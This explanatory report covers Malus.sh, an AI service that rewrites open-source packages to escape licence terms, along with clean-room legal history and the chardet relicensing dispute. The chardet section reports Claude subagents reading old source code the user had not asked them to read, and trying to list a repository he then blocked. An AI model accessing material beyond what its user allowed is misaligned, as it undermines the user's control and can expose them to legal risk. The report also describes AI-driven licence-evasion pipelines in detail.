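# Malus.sh and the fears of open-source developers about AI rewrites

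## Open-source licences, volunteer upkeep and clean-room rewriting

Malus.sh is a satirical website that also sells a working service. For a small fee, AI agents (programs that do tasks largely on their own) rewrite a piece of open-source software so that the buyer does not have to credit its authors or follow its licence. Two software engineers, Dylan Ayrey and Mike Nolan, presented the idea on 31 January 2026 at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, and developers began sharing the site in March. The site set off an argument about whether cheap AI rewrites could make open-source licences pointless, and what would then happen to the volunteers who rely on them. It automates the clean-room rewrite, a method that dates back to the personal computer business of the early 1980s.

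### Packages and the people behind them

Open-source software has a public licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share its source code, the text that programmers write. Most programs today contain a good deal of it. A developer building an online shop, for example, usually relies on packages published by other people to handle dates or compress images. The developer lists these packages in a short file, and a tool downloads them, then the packages they need, and so on. Programmers call each one a dependency because the program will not run without it. A file that names ten packages can bring in hundreds, each with its own licence and written by people the developer has never heard of.

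A package's maintainer keeps it working by reading bug reports, reviewing changes that strangers send in, closing security holes and publishing new releases. Many maintainers do this unpaid in their spare time. Users mostly benefit without noticing, since the fixes arrive with the next download. But they have no right to this work, because the common licences supply the software "as is" and do not oblige its developers to repair it if it breaks. Users, in turn, only have to meet the licence's terms, which often require just one short notice.

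### What the licences require

Permissive licences require very little. The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License*, the standard text of the best-known one, lets anyone use, copy, modify, sublicense and sell the software. The only condition is that the copyright and permission notices stay in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), a commentary for programmers, gives the licence's length as 171 words and calls this condition "Attribution and Notice". Attribution, or credit to the original authors, is all that many volunteers get from the companies that use their code.

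The MIT licence allows later versions to carry different terms. A company may take an MIT package, improve it, keep the improvements secret and sell the result under its own restrictive terms, as long as it includes the original notice. The BSD and Apache licences are permissive in the same way.

Copyleft licences contain the rule about later versions. Under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), or AGPL, anyone who passes on a modified version must license "the entire work, as a whole" on the same terms and supply the source code with it. The AGPL is a stricter variant of the GPL, the original copyleft licence. The GPL's conditions apply only when somebody hands over a copy, so a company can change a GPL program and run it on its own servers for the public without releasing the changes. *Do I need to provide access to source code under the AGPLv3*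 quotes section 13 of the AGPL, which closes this gap by requiring anyone who modifies the program to offer its source to everyone who uses it over a network.

The LGPL, or Lesser GPL, is less strict than the GPL and suits libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use for particular tasks. A closed-source program can use an LGPL library without coming under the licence itself, but anyone who distributes a modified version of the library must keep that version under the LGPL and make its source available.

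A company that sells closed software usually only has to add an entry to a credits file when it uses an MIT-licensed dependency, but an AGPL dependency may oblige it to publish its product's code.

### How far copyright reaches

All these licences work by permitting things that copyright would otherwise forbid. Under the AGPL, nobody has to accept the licence to receive or run a program. People need to accept it only to change the program or pass it on, because those acts "infringe copyright if you do not accept this License". The AGPL also defines modifying as copying or adapting a work "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". A person who does nothing that needs permission therefore never takes on the conditions. The MIT notice rule is limited in the same way, because it applies only to copies and substantial portions of the original.

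Copyright covers more than exact copies. The owner of a work also controls derivative works, which are new works based on it, such as a translation, a film of a novel, or a program converted line by line into another programming language. *Cleanroom as a Service*, an article about Malus on Plagiarism Today, a site that covers copyright, gives the example of fan fiction. Fan fiction usually copies no sentences from the original, but it is still an unlicensed derivative work because characters and places are protected themselves.

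Copyright does not protect ideas. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Baker v. Selden*, a dispute over bookkeeping decided on 19 January 1880, though lawyers cite it to 1879. Charles Selden had published a book, with blank forms at the back, on a system that showed a day's, week's or month's accounts on a single page or two facing pages. Baker sold account books for much the same system, with the columns and headings arranged differently. Justice Bradley wrote for the Court that the copyright in the book gave Selden no exclusive right to the system. In the full text, published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, Bradley compares the book to a treatise on medicines. Its author can stop others from reprinting the treatise but cannot stop them from making the medicine. The author would need a patent for that, which an office grants only after examining whether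 the invention is new. Bradley wrote that granting the same monopoly without an examination would be "a surprise and a fraud upon the public".

Bradley added that anyone who uses Selden's system has to rule lines and write headings rather like Selden's. Where nobody can use a method without reproducing some of the author's forms, he reasoned, those forms are also free for practical use. This point became important for software.

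Congress later put the rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, which denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation". Owens (1993), in *Software Reverse Engineering and Cleanrooming, When Is It Infringement?*, traces how courts applied it to programs, treating the code a programmer writes as expression but not the process it carries out. A program also has layers between those two, such as the way its parts fit together. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the program's idea was the efficient running of a dental laboratory and that everything else, including the program's structure, was protected expression. On that view, a rewrite could infringe even if every line were new. Another appeals court rejected such broad protection in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). Band and Katoh (2011), who acknowledge that they have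 long argued on the side of companies that make compatible software, call that decision a landmark in *Interfaces on Trial 2.0* and report that most later US courts followed it. Plagiarism Today's advice that avoiding the code most likely avoids infringement is therefore a fair rule of thumb, but not a guarantee for a rewrite that closely tracks the original's inner design.

### The IBM clones

When IBM's personal computer took over the market in the early 1980s, rivals wanted to sell machines that ran the same programs. They could buy most of the parts, but not the BIOS, a small program built into the machine that starts it up and lets other software reach the keyboard, screen and disks. IBM held the copyright, and a machine whose BIOS behaved differently would not run IBM software reliably.

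A clean-room rewrite gets around this in stages. One team analyses the original program and writes a specification that describes everything it does, including its inputs, outputs and handling of failures, but contains none of its code. A lawyer may then check that the specification contains no protected material. A second team that has never seen the original writes a new program from the specification alone, and the engineers test whether it behaves like the old one. Both teams keep records because the company may have to prove in court that it followed this process.

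The separation matters because of how US courts decide whether someone copied a work. An owner who sues must prove that the copyright is valid and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. Direct proof of copying is rare, so, as Owens explains, courts accept circumstantial evidence that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are substantially similar. A programmer who never had access can write something similar without infringing copyright, since independent creation is a defence. It is not a defence against a patent, which covers a method even if someone else invents it independently. The clean room is thus largely a way to produce evidence of independent creation in advance.

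Accounts differ on who first rewrote IBM's BIOS in a clean room. Ayrey and Nolan built their FOSDEM talk around Phoenix Technologies, and Plagiarism Today credits Phoenix with the first compatible BIOS. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys that has written about Malus, uses Compaq as its example. Columbia Data Products was ahead of both, with its MPC 1600, which went on sale in June 1982 with a lawfully reverse-engineered BIOS. Compaq's portable computer followed in March 1983. Phoenix announced its version only in July 1984 but, unlike the other two, licensed it to other manufacturers, who could then make clones without running their own clean rooms. Phoenix also advertised the strictness of its clean room, where the programmer had not read IBM's code or previously worked with Intel processors.

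IBM pursued three less careful companies, Corona Data Systems, Eagle Computer and Handwell, for copying its BIOS, and all three had to write new ones. In August 1983 a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin*, a dispute over copies of the Apple II, that copyright covers this kind of built-in program. The ruling made plain copying dangerous but did not settle whether a clean-room copy was safe. IBM's disputes over the BIOS ended in settlements, so the famous clones led to no judgment that the method was legal.

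### What the courts accepted

*Intel vs NEC* (Babbage, 2023) recounts the processor case in which a US court first relied, indirectly, on clean-room work. In March 1984 the Japanese company NEC launched the V20, a chip that could replace Intel's 8088, the processor in the IBM PC. Intel told NEC's customers that the V20 infringed its copyright in the microcode, the internal program that turns each instruction into steps the circuits can carry out. NEC asked a court to declare that the chip did not infringe.

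One of the engineers who worked on NEC's original microcode had earlier extracted and studied Intel's, so it was not clean-room work. The two programs differed in many ways, including the width of each instruction (29 bits in NEC's, 21 in Intel's), but some passages were strikingly alike, including the way both dealt with a hardware bug. After the trial hearings of 1986, NEC's lawyers thought they might lose, so they ordered a replacement. One engineer wrote a specification. Another, Gary Davidian, who had never seen Intel's code, wrote new microcode from it at home, using a software emulator and a set of tests and regularly asking NEC in Tokyo questions. He was given six months and finished in 15 days.

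The replacement was more useful as evidence than as a product. Davidian's code also resembled Intel's in places. If someone with no access to the original wrote similar passages, it was probably because the task left little choice, as Bradley had argued about the ruled lines. Tech Monitor reported at the end of the hearings that NEC found the new code very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences.

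Judge Gray ruled for NEC in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* in February 1989 (Gray, 1989). He agreed with Intel that microcode is a computer program and that copyright can cover it. But he also wrote that copying an expression is not infringement when the expression is inseparable from the idea, and that the accused party must show that such constraints existed. Davidian's code, which Gray called "compelling evidence", helped NEC show this.

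The judge also found that Intel had forfeited its copyright, because some licensees had sold chips without a copyright notice. Babbage describes the finding of no infringement as independent of the forfeiture, and Tech Monitor called the forfeiture comparatively minor, although the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* put it first, which could suggest that NEC won on a technicality. The case therefore supports the clean-room argument, but the clean-room code served as evidence about NEC's original microcode, which NEC went on selling in the V20.

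*Altai* came closer to testing the clean-room method. After Altai discovered that one of its programmers had put a competitor's code into its product, it had other programmers, who had not seen that code, rewrite the affected parts. The appeals court upheld a finding that the rewritten version did not infringe copyright.

Courts have also excused companies that did not use a clean room. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), US appeals courts allowed companies to reverse-engineer a rival's code to make compatible products. The European Union included a similar permission in its 1991 Software Directive, though Band and Katoh note that the finished product must still not infringe. Those disputes were about access to code that its owner had kept hidden. Anyone can read open-source code, so a dispute over it can only be about what the reader does next.

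No court has ruled that calling a process a "clean room" is enough to avoid liability. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), written by a group of US lawyers and mainly about trade secrets, warns that following all of its recommendations would not prove a clean room effective. Whether a clean room was effective is a question of fact for a judge or jury.

### What a rewrite used to cost

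Any company could have used a clean room to rewrite an open-source package, as Phoenix did with the BIOS, but it seldom made sense. Plagiarism Today points out that a clean room needs at least two people, working one after the other, so it was often easier to use the open-source code and comply with the licence. The Sedona Conference lists further possible components: a team that writes the specification, a development team screened from the original, someone to monitor what passes between them, and a written protocol, often with lawyers involved. Marks & Clerk describe the old process as "painfully slow and astronomically expensive".

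The BIOS was only about eight kilobytes of code, yet Phoenix's rewrite reportedly took some four months of engineering. Davidian took only 15 days, but that leaves out what NEC had supplied beforehand, and the fee. One book put Davidian's earnings at $250,000, a figure Davidian disclaimed. Companies paid such sums because a whole market for computers or chips depended on the result. Nobody would spend anything like that to avoid crediting the author of a date-handling package. Copyleft gave companies a stronger motive, but they could usually find another package or negotiate separate terms with the owner for less than a rewrite would cost.

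Malus gives the work of both teams to language models, AI systems that have learned to write text and code from large amounts of both. This removes most of the wage costs, but courts have yet to decide whether such a model counts as a programmer who has never seen the original.

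## What Malus.sh is and how it works

Malus began as the punchline of a conference talk, which itself began with a disagreement over a piece of security software. Dylan Ayrey founded Truffle Security, a computer security company built on TruffleHog, an open-source program that Ayrey wrote. TruffleHog searches code for passwords and access keys accidentally left in it. Mike Nolan is a software architect who works with the UN Development Programme and studies the economics of open source. FOSDEM's *Mike Nolan* (2026), a speaker's biography, lists earlier jobs at Amazon and UNICEF and recent papers on how layoffs affect open-source communities.

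### The talk at FOSDEM

Their talk, *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick*, had a 50-minute slot in the conference's Legal & Policy track on the evening of 31 January 2026. Most of it was a comic history of copyright, with sound effects and jumps through time. The two also showed things they had rewritten with AI, including Charles Selden's bookkeeping manual, the book at the centre of *Baker v. Selden*. They had an AI tool reword the manual, then put the result on sale at Amazon. They said this took about ten minutes, most of which they spent arguing about the cover.

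Baker, by contrast, had to learn Selden's system, write it up and get it printed, which Ayrey guessed took a year or more. Ayrey asked whether the Supreme Court would have ruled the same way if restating someone's idea had taken ten minutes. Ayrey and Nolan had also interviewed an engineer named Dave, who studied IBM's BIOS for Phoenix and wrote the specification. Dave disliked the thought of people copying a product that others had paid to develop. When they pointed out that Phoenix had done something similar, he answered that Phoenix had at least put in work of its own.

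Ayrey and Nolan told the audience that Baker won for the same reason. But Justice Bradley's opinion rests on the difference between copyright and patents and gives Baker no credit for effort. Cheap rewriting therefore doesn't change the rule, but it does let more people afford to use it, which nobody had to consider in 1880.

The talk ended in a staged quarrel. Nolan played a founder who wanted to sell companies rewrites of all open-source software. He said customers would avoid emergencies such as the 2021 security hole in Log4j, a logging package used in many Java programs. They would also be safe from maintainers who sabotage their own work, as the maintainer of node-ipc did by adding code that wiped files on computers in Russia and Belarus. Ayrey called the plan exploitative and protested that the website was only a proof of concept. Nolan then revealed that it could take payments through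 Stripe.

### MongoDB and TruffleHog

In the abstract of *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick*, Ayrey and Nolan trace their interest to 2025. They write that the database company MongoDB used an AI agent that year to recreate thousands of lines of a copyleft program and put the result under the permissive Apache licence. MongoDB used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and left its prompts (the written instructions to the AI) in the repository.

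They do not name the project in the abstract, but Nolan did on stage. He said MongoDB had taken 700 rules from TruffleHog, Ayrey's own program. Ayrey agreed and said the job was so messy that some of the original code ended up in the new version. An email exchange followed, but Ayrey gave no details about it. TruffleHog belongs to Ayrey's company, Truffle Security. Debian, a Linux distribution whose volunteers record the licence of each package they include, lists the company as the copyright holder and the licence as the AGPL.

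Neither speaker named the MongoDB product, but it is almost certainly Kingfisher, which does the same job as TruffleHog. MongoDB's *Introducing Kingfisher* (16 June 2025) advertises "over 700 rules". Each rule describes the pattern of one kind of key, so that the scanner can recognise, say, an Amazon key in a million lines of text. The project index Ecosyste.ms lists Kingfisher's licence as Apache 2.0.

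According to MongoDB, however, one of its security engineers began writing Kingfisher in July 2024 out of frustration with existing scanners. The engineer started from a copy of Nosey Parker, another scanner, whose Apache licence allows this. MongoDB mentions TruffleHog only in a speed comparison, in which Kingfisher is faster, and does not discuss using AI to rewrite anyone's rules.

So the accusation comes from one side, and Ayrey's company has a competing product. The prompts would be strong evidence of what MongoDB did if they are as Ayrey and Nolan describe them. It is harder to judge how much of it infringed copyright. The company that issues a key decides what the key looks like, so two programmers working independently would write similar patterns to find it. Bradley's point about ruled lines could therefore apply to the patterns, but it would not excuse copying any code around them.

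MongoDB has since replaced the rules. *Kingfisher v2.0.0* takes its built-in set from the catalogue of another project, Betterleaks, with some detectors from a third, Veles. MongoDB said it made the change to give developers a shared format and a common place to work on rules. The release notes do not mention the dispute.

Even by Ayrey's account, MongoDB had the AI work directly from TruffleHog's code, without the clean room that Malus adds.

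### From a list of packages to new code

A Malus customer uploads the file that lists a program's dependencies. According to *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source Into the Public Domain*, an article on the technology site Techstrong.ai, the files Malus accepts include the standard ones for JavaScript, Python and Rust. An order can contain up to 50 packages of up to 10 MB each. The customer pays through Stripe.

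One set of agents then reads each package's public documentation, including the README file that introduces it, the descriptions of the functions that other programs can call, and the type definitions, which state what kind of data each function takes and returns. The agents use this material to write a specification, and a separate set of agents writes new code from it. According to 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright*, Malus also runs performance tests and scans the new code for common vulnerabilities.

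The customer gets the code under the "MalusCorp-0 License", which requires no attribution and has no copyleft terms. Ayrey and Nolan promise on the site that the code is legally distinct from the original. They present this as a way around both kinds of licence described earlier. In theory, a company could drop an MIT notice, or keep its own source code closed while using a rewritten AGPL package.

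Malus.sh charges one cent per kilobyte across all the packages, so 500 KB of dependencies costs $5. Lodash, a popular collection of small JavaScript functions, costs $13.78, which implies a size of 1,378 KB. A package at the 10 MB limit would cost about $100, and the largest possible order about $5,000.

The charge depends on a package's size, not its licence, so buyers can get very different benefits for the same money. Lodash has an MIT licence, so the $13.78 only frees the buyer from keeping one short notice. The same sum spent on an AGPL package of the same size might free a company from having to publish its product's source code. Size is also only a rough guide to how difficult the work is, since a small package can contain a hard algorithm and a large one can be mostly simple functions.

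### Which parts are a joke

Malus, pronounced "malice", is written as a parody of a corporate sales page. The customer testimonials are invented, and one supposed customer is named "Dr. Heinrich Offshore". The promised offshore legal indemnity and the $50,000 package are also jokes. The sales copy is openly contemptuous of volunteers, with lines such as "Those maintainers worked for free—why should they get credit?"

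Nolan told 404 Media that Malus is a registered company with a bank account and that customers who pay receive the code. "It works," Nolan said. Nolan wanted a working service because developers had largely dismissed earlier research on the economics of open source, and Nolan expected them to dismiss pure satire too.

Malus is probably a real service. Nolan's own statement supports this, and Plagiarism Today writes that The PrimeTime, a YouTube channel about programming, found the service running and taking money. Some of the press took it for a mock-up, and *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source Into the Public Domain* describes it as a fake service with a fabricated technical explanation.

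Nolan called Malus.sh profitable but put its income at "probably hundreds" of dollars. At a cent per kilobyte, $300 would pay for 30 MB of packages, or about 22 copies of Lodash. A few curious developers could account for all of it. The income shows that people can buy a rewrite, but it is far too small to suggest that companies are replacing their dependencies this way.

### What the agents have seen

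Ayrey and Nolan claim on the site that their agents have "never seen" the original source code. This claim goes further than the clean-room practice of the 1980s, in which the specification writers studied the original. At Phoenix, for example, Dave read IBM's BIOS in detail and studied how other programs used it in undocumented ways.

Public descriptions of Malus differ on whether its agents read the original code. 404 Media writes that the service will "ingest any piece of software you give" it, which suggests that they do. But "ingest" may be meant loosely, since the customer uploads only a list and the service has to fetch everything else. The same article says that one agent writes the specification and another writes the code, but it doesn't say what the specification agent reads.

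On stage, Ayrey and Nolan used the older method, in which the specification writer works from the source code. Their example was left-pad, a JavaScript package short enough to fit on one slide, which became famous in 2016 when its maintainer deleted it and broke software around the world. They pasted its entire source code into ChatGPT and asked for a detailed specification, which came out longer than the program. Then they pasted the specification into a new ChatGPT conversation and asked for the library.

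The paid service may work differently from the demonstration and keep source code away from both sets of agents, but outsiders cannot check. Plagiarism Today notes that Ayrey and Nolan do not say which language models they use, and that the "Our Robots" link at the foot of the site was dead.

What reached the agents that wrote the code matters more for a copyright defence. Keeping the source from the specification writers as well would lower the risk of protected expression reaching the new code, but the product would suffer, because documentation is rarely complete and programs often rely on undocumented behaviour. A rewrite based only on a README could match every documented function and still break the customer's software.

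Neither arrangement controls what was in the language model's training data. That data may have included the package, in which case "never seen" is true only of the files the model received for that order. Left-pad is a poor test because it is short and has been discussed widely enough that a model could reproduce it from training.

### Speed and quality

All the published timings come from Ayrey and Nolan. They say left-pad took ten seconds. In the recorded talk, they said that Spacewar, one of the earliest video games, took about three seconds to recreate for a web browser. The Apple II was the hardest job and took about an hour. The result ran on an emulator (a program that imitates the old machine) and accepted commands, and Ayrey was surprised that it worked. According to the talk, Franklin, the company that lost to Apple in court in 1983, needed almost four years for its own rewrite.

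Ayrey and Nolan's boldest figures are estimates. *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source Into the Public Domain* suggests that Phoenix's BIOS rewrite might now take less than five minutes. Ayrey and Nolan also state in the abstract that AI agents can recreate 90% of the open-source supply chain in seconds, but they don't explain the number there. Several of their examples are old, well-known programs that have been written about extensively. A company's dependencies include many obscure packages with thin documentation, and AI agents would probably do worse at recreating those.

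Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the code that Malus delivers. The PrimeTime's purchase shows that Malus takes orders, and Plagiarism Today reports no measurements of the resulting code. A simple test would be to buy a rewrite of a package that has many automated tests and run those tests on the new code. The share that passed would show how closely the rewrite matches the original's behavior. Comparing the text of the two versions would show whether any of the original code had been copied.

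Nolan promised on stage that the packages would be "100%" free of CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of known security holes. This is little evidence of quality, because new code has no entries until someone examines it. Log4j had been in use for years before researchers found its notorious hole, and a new rewrite could contain a similar mistake that no one is looking for. An automated scan will catch some familiar errors, but it cannot show that a package is safe.

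### Phalus, the free copy

By 24 March 2026, less than two weeks after developers began sharing Malus, someone had written a specification for a free version called Phalus, short for Private Headless Automated License Uncoupling System. The specification, which appears on the Docs.rs page *phalus 0.6.1*, describes a program that users run on their own computers without an account. They pay only the language model provider.

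Phalus follows the process that Ayrey and Nolan describe, but its rules are public. It accepts dependency lists from eight programming ecosystems. For each package, a program collects the documentation and passes it to Agent A, which writes the specification. A filter rejects source files, and users cannot switch it off. Phalus also excludes the original's test files, because tests can reveal how the code works internally. By default, it removes code examples longer than ten lines.

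Agent A produces ten documents, which cover the public functions, the error messages and a list of test cases, among other things. Agent B receives only these documents and writes the code. By default, the agents are separated by running in two independent conversations with a language model, and in the sample log both use the same model. Users who want stricter separation can run the agents in separate processes or containers, which are sealed-off environments on the same computer.

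The program then checks whether the new code runs, passes its tests and offers all the functions in the specification. These tests come from Agent A's documents, so if Agent A misunderstands what a function should do, Agent B will write it incorrectly and the code will still pass.

Phalus also compares the new code with the original source and flags a package if the similarity score exceeds 70%. The score combines several measures, such as how many words the two versions share and how similar their structure is. Function names have to match, or programs that use the package would stop working, so high overlap there is normal under the specification. Users can change the 70% limit, and no court has adopted such a number. A rewrite could score far below it and still contain a copied passage.

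The program logs every step and records checksums (short codes that change if anyone alters a document) for the files that pass between the agents. The specification calls this log "the legal evidence backing the clean room claim". It is better evidence than anything Ayrey and Nolan have published about Malus, since a court could see exactly what Agent B received. But the log cannot record what the model learned in training. Agent B's instructions include the sentence "You have NEVER seen the original source code", which is false if the model was trained on the package's code.

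Users choose the licence for the finished code, such as MIT or Apache, and can ask for it in a different programming language. The developers say in an ethical notice that Phalus is for research, education and open discussion, and that they do not mean to encourage licence evasion. They also call the legality of AI clean-room rewrites "unsettled law". Docs.rs' *phalus 0.7.0*, a later version, repeats the notice and credits Ayrey and Nolan. Phalus's own licence, 0BSD, does not require attribution.

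Phalus is a copy of Malus made from a public description, so its code doesn't show how Malus works internally. But anyone with access to a suitable language model can use Phalus to run the same process themselves, even if Ayrey and Nolan close their site.

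## The chardet dispute

Ten days before developers began sharing Malus, a volunteer used AI to replace the copyleft package chardet with a permissively licensed one. Chardet is a Python library that works out how text is encoded. Computers store text as numbers, and an encoding is the table that matches those numbers to characters. Using the wrong table turns a Japanese web page into gibberish, so chardet looks for patterns in the data and guesses which table the writer used. People download chardet more than 130 million times a month, largely because Requests, the main Python library for fetching web pages, has long relied on it.

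### A licence nobody could change

Mark Pilgrim published chardet in 2006. He had translated it from Mozilla's detection code and kept that code's licence, the LGPL. In 2011 Pilgrim deleted his websites, code repositories and social media accounts. Other programmers kept chardet going, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012, unpaid and alongside a full-time job.

Blanchard disliked the licence almost from the start. In elvex's *He rewrote chardet with Claude. The internet blew up. Here's his take* (2026), a podcast hosted by former colleagues, he recalls a 2015 conversation with Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python. Van Rossum asked about adding chardet to the standard library, the packages included with every copy of Python, but the LGPL prevented it. To change the licence, Blanchard would have needed permission from Pilgrim and every other code contributor. He heard second-hand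 that someone had reached Pilgrim, who replied that he couldn't change it either, because his own version was based on LGPL code.

The library's design was also a problem. Blanchard writes in *chardet rewrite controversy*, his account of the affair, that version 5.2.0 correctly identified 65% of his test files and processed 55 files a second. Version 6.0.0 raised accuracy to 88% but processed only 11 files a second, because every new language added more detectors that had to examine every byte. He didn't want to spend months on a redesign that would still be under the LGPL.

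### Five days with Claude

Blanchard typed a list of requirements on his phone. The new version had to keep chardet's name and public functions, be fast and accurate, need no other packages, and not be based on any GPL or LGPL code. In late February 2026 he gave the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and five days later it was done.

He used Claude mainly for speed. He also expected people to doubt any code he wrote himself, because he had known the old version for over a decade.

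He released version 7.0.0 on 2 March under the MIT licence. According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), the new version correctly identified the encoding of 96.8% of 2,179 test files, 2.3 percentage points more than 6.0.0. It ran 41 times faster than 6.0.0 when compiled into machine code and 28 times faster as ordinary Python.

Other reports give different numbers, mostly because Blanchard kept changing the library and the tests. Later in March, chardet's changelog listed 98.2% accuracy on 2,510 files. The PyPI download page for *chardet-rust*, a spin-off project, repeats other early figures of 98.1% accuracy, against 88.2% for version 6.0.0, and 43 times the speed. By August, chardet's documentation listed 99.7% accuracy on 3,138 files and 315 times the speed.

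The original release notes imply that 6.0.0 was right 94.5% of the time, but the later comparison put the same version at 88.2%. So the gain in accuracy was between 2 and 10 points, depending on the test files. The project made all these measurements itself, but they all show a large increase in speed.

### Pilgrim's objection and Blanchard's reply

On 4 March, after about 15 years of public silence, Pilgrim opened a complaint titled "No right to relicense this project" on chardet's GitHub page. The programmer Simon Willison quotes it at length, along with Blanchard's answer, in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (2026).

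Pilgrim thanked the maintainers for their work, then argued that they were violating the LGPL, which requires modified versions to stay under the same licence. He said it didn't matter that they called 7.0.0 a complete rewrite, because they'd had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code" and so it wasn't a clean-room implementation. He added that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

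Blanchard conceded that he had worked on the old code for over a decade and that nothing had separated the people who knew it from the people writing the new version. But he called a clean room "a means to an end, not the end itself". Its purpose is to make sure the new code isn't a derivative work, and he thought he could show that by measuring how similar the new code was to the old. The plagiarism checker JPlag found almost no similarity between the two versions. He had also started in an empty repository without the old source, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, and then reviewed and tested every piece.

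Pilgrim's argument about exposure would not be enough to win a US copyright case, because he would also have to show substantial similarity. The LGPL's rule about modified versions applies only if 7.0.0 is a modified version, which the two men dispute.

Still, Blanchard gave up the main advantage of a clean room, which is that the process is evidence of independent work. He wrote the requirements, knew the old code and reviewed everything Claude produced, so he could have steered it towards familiar solutions without meaning to. Claude had also learned from chardet's code in training. In a lawsuit, Blanchard would have to rely on the finished code to show that the work was independent.

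### What Claude read

The claim that Claude had no access to the old source was wrong. Blanchard had published the plans that Claude worked from, and Willison noticed that one of them had Claude look at metadata/charsets.py, a file from the old version that lists character encodings and their properties.

Blanchard later went through the transcripts and published a log of every time Claude had looked at old code. On the first day, 25 February, one of Claude's subagents (helper agents it starts for smaller tasks) tried to list the files in his local copy of chardet. He refused permission and moved the empty repository to another folder. But he himself told Claude to fetch charsets.py, because he wanted the new version to sort encodings into the same historical periods as the old one. He also pointed it to two files used to prepare training data for chardet's statistical models. The next day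 Claude read another old file to see which options the public functions accepted.

The most serious case came on 27 February, when Claude was adding support for some options from version 6.0.0. Its subagents downloaded universaldetector.py from GitHub to check how the old code handled those options, and read all of its roughly 567 lines. Blanchard hadn't asked them to do this. The file coordinates the old detection process and contains patterns that go back to Mozilla. Blanchard admits that this was "exactly the kind of exposure" he had wanted to avoid.

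The first of his two defences is that Claude had written and committed the detection engine two days earlier, so the file can't have shaped its first version. The public commit history supports this, so any influence would be limited to the compatibility code and whatever Claude changed afterwards.

Blanchard's other defence is that he wrote most of what Claude read. Git, the system that tracks changes to the code, attributes 510 of the file's lines to him, 32 to Pilgrim and 25 to other people. This defence is weaker, because Git attributes a line to whoever last changed it, even if the idea and most of the wording are someone else's. The argument works better for charsets.py, which Blanchard wrote from scratch for version 6.0.0, because he can license his own independent work however he likes.

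Blanchard also reports that Git attributes none of the 3,931 lines in 7.0.0 to Pilgrim, even with its most thorough search for copied code. Pilgrim still had 1,207 lines in 6.0.0. This is good evidence that nobody pasted in the old lines, but Git would not detect a line that Claude had reworded.

### What a similarity score can show

JPlag is better at catching disguised copying. It turns each program into a sequence of tokens, which stand for elements such as a function call or an assignment, and ignores names and layout. It then looks for matching runs of tokens and works out how much of each program they cover. The average combines the shares for the two programs, while the maximum is the larger one. Blanchard ran it on every pair of consecutive versions, and also compared the first release with the new one. These are four of the results:

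| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

In his first reply to Pilgrim, he gave nearly the same maximums, 1.29% against the previous release and 0.64% against version 1.1. On the podcast he called 0.6% the average, but that figure looks like the maximum from one of the comparisons with an early version.

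The average is a poor measure here. It fell to 3.3% between 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, even though 6.0.0 kept the old detection code and Blanchard himself calls it a derivative. He had added so much automatically generated data that the old code made up only a small part of the whole. The maximum of 1.30% is more informative. It comes from three matches totaling 47 tokens: some import statements, the setup of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that happened to resemble an unrelated passage.

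So Claude didn't copy much of the old text. But in *The relicensing of chardet*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, Corbet (2026) points out that a program can be a derivative work without sharing any text with the original. If an AI translated chardet into Lisp, a programming language that looks nothing like Python, the similarity score would be very low, but most people would still say that the Lisp version was derived from chardet. Pilgrim's own version was also a translation into another programming language, and he treated it as bound by Mozilla's licence.

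Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, starting from the chardet dispute. They had AI agents rewrite six copyleft Python projects and repair each new program until it passed a fixed set of tests, with no manual editing. The researchers asked for a completely new structure in 54 of the rewrites. Of these, 42 had an average JPlag similarity below 25%, and six were below 5%, although every agent had the original code in its working folder.

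Scores also varied widely when the researchers repeated the same task. They ran 18 combinations of project and agent three times each, and in seven of them the three scores fell on both sides of the 25% line. A low score can therefore be partly luck, and there is no agreed score below which code counts as independent. Phalus, the free version of Malus, flags anything over 70%, while Blanchard offered a score of about 1% as proof of independence.

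This weakens Blanchard's evidence about how Claude worked more than his evidence about what it produced. Chardet's score is very low even for this experiment, in which unrelated rewrites scored up to 10.5% against each other. But an agent that had studied the old code closely could also have written code that scored low, and without the transcripts nobody could tell whether Claude had done so.

Better detectors don't seem to solve this yet. *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 282 real projects. An agent described what each program did, then rebuilt it from the descriptions with the source hidden. The best detector that could handle the whole test scored 0.66 at telling pairs with a shared origin from independent ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It picked the true source from 20 candidates for 22% of the rewrites. Only 1% of cases also met a stricter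 condition, that the detector rate the source as more similar to the rewrite than to independent programs of the same kind.

Hu and colleagues call all their rewrites derived because they know where each one came from. A court might disagree, since a clean room produces rewrites in roughly the same way. Even a perfect detector would show only that one program came from another, and a judge would still have to decide whether the new program contained anything from the original that copyright protects.

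### The legal argument

US courts usually make that decision with a test from *Altai*, a 1992 case about a rewritten program. The court first separates the original program into layers, from its general purpose down to individual lines. It then removes everything that copyright doesn't cover, such as ideas, standard techniques and anything the task requires, and compares what is left with the rewrite. Under this test, the Lisp translation would probably count as copying, because it keeps the original's structure.

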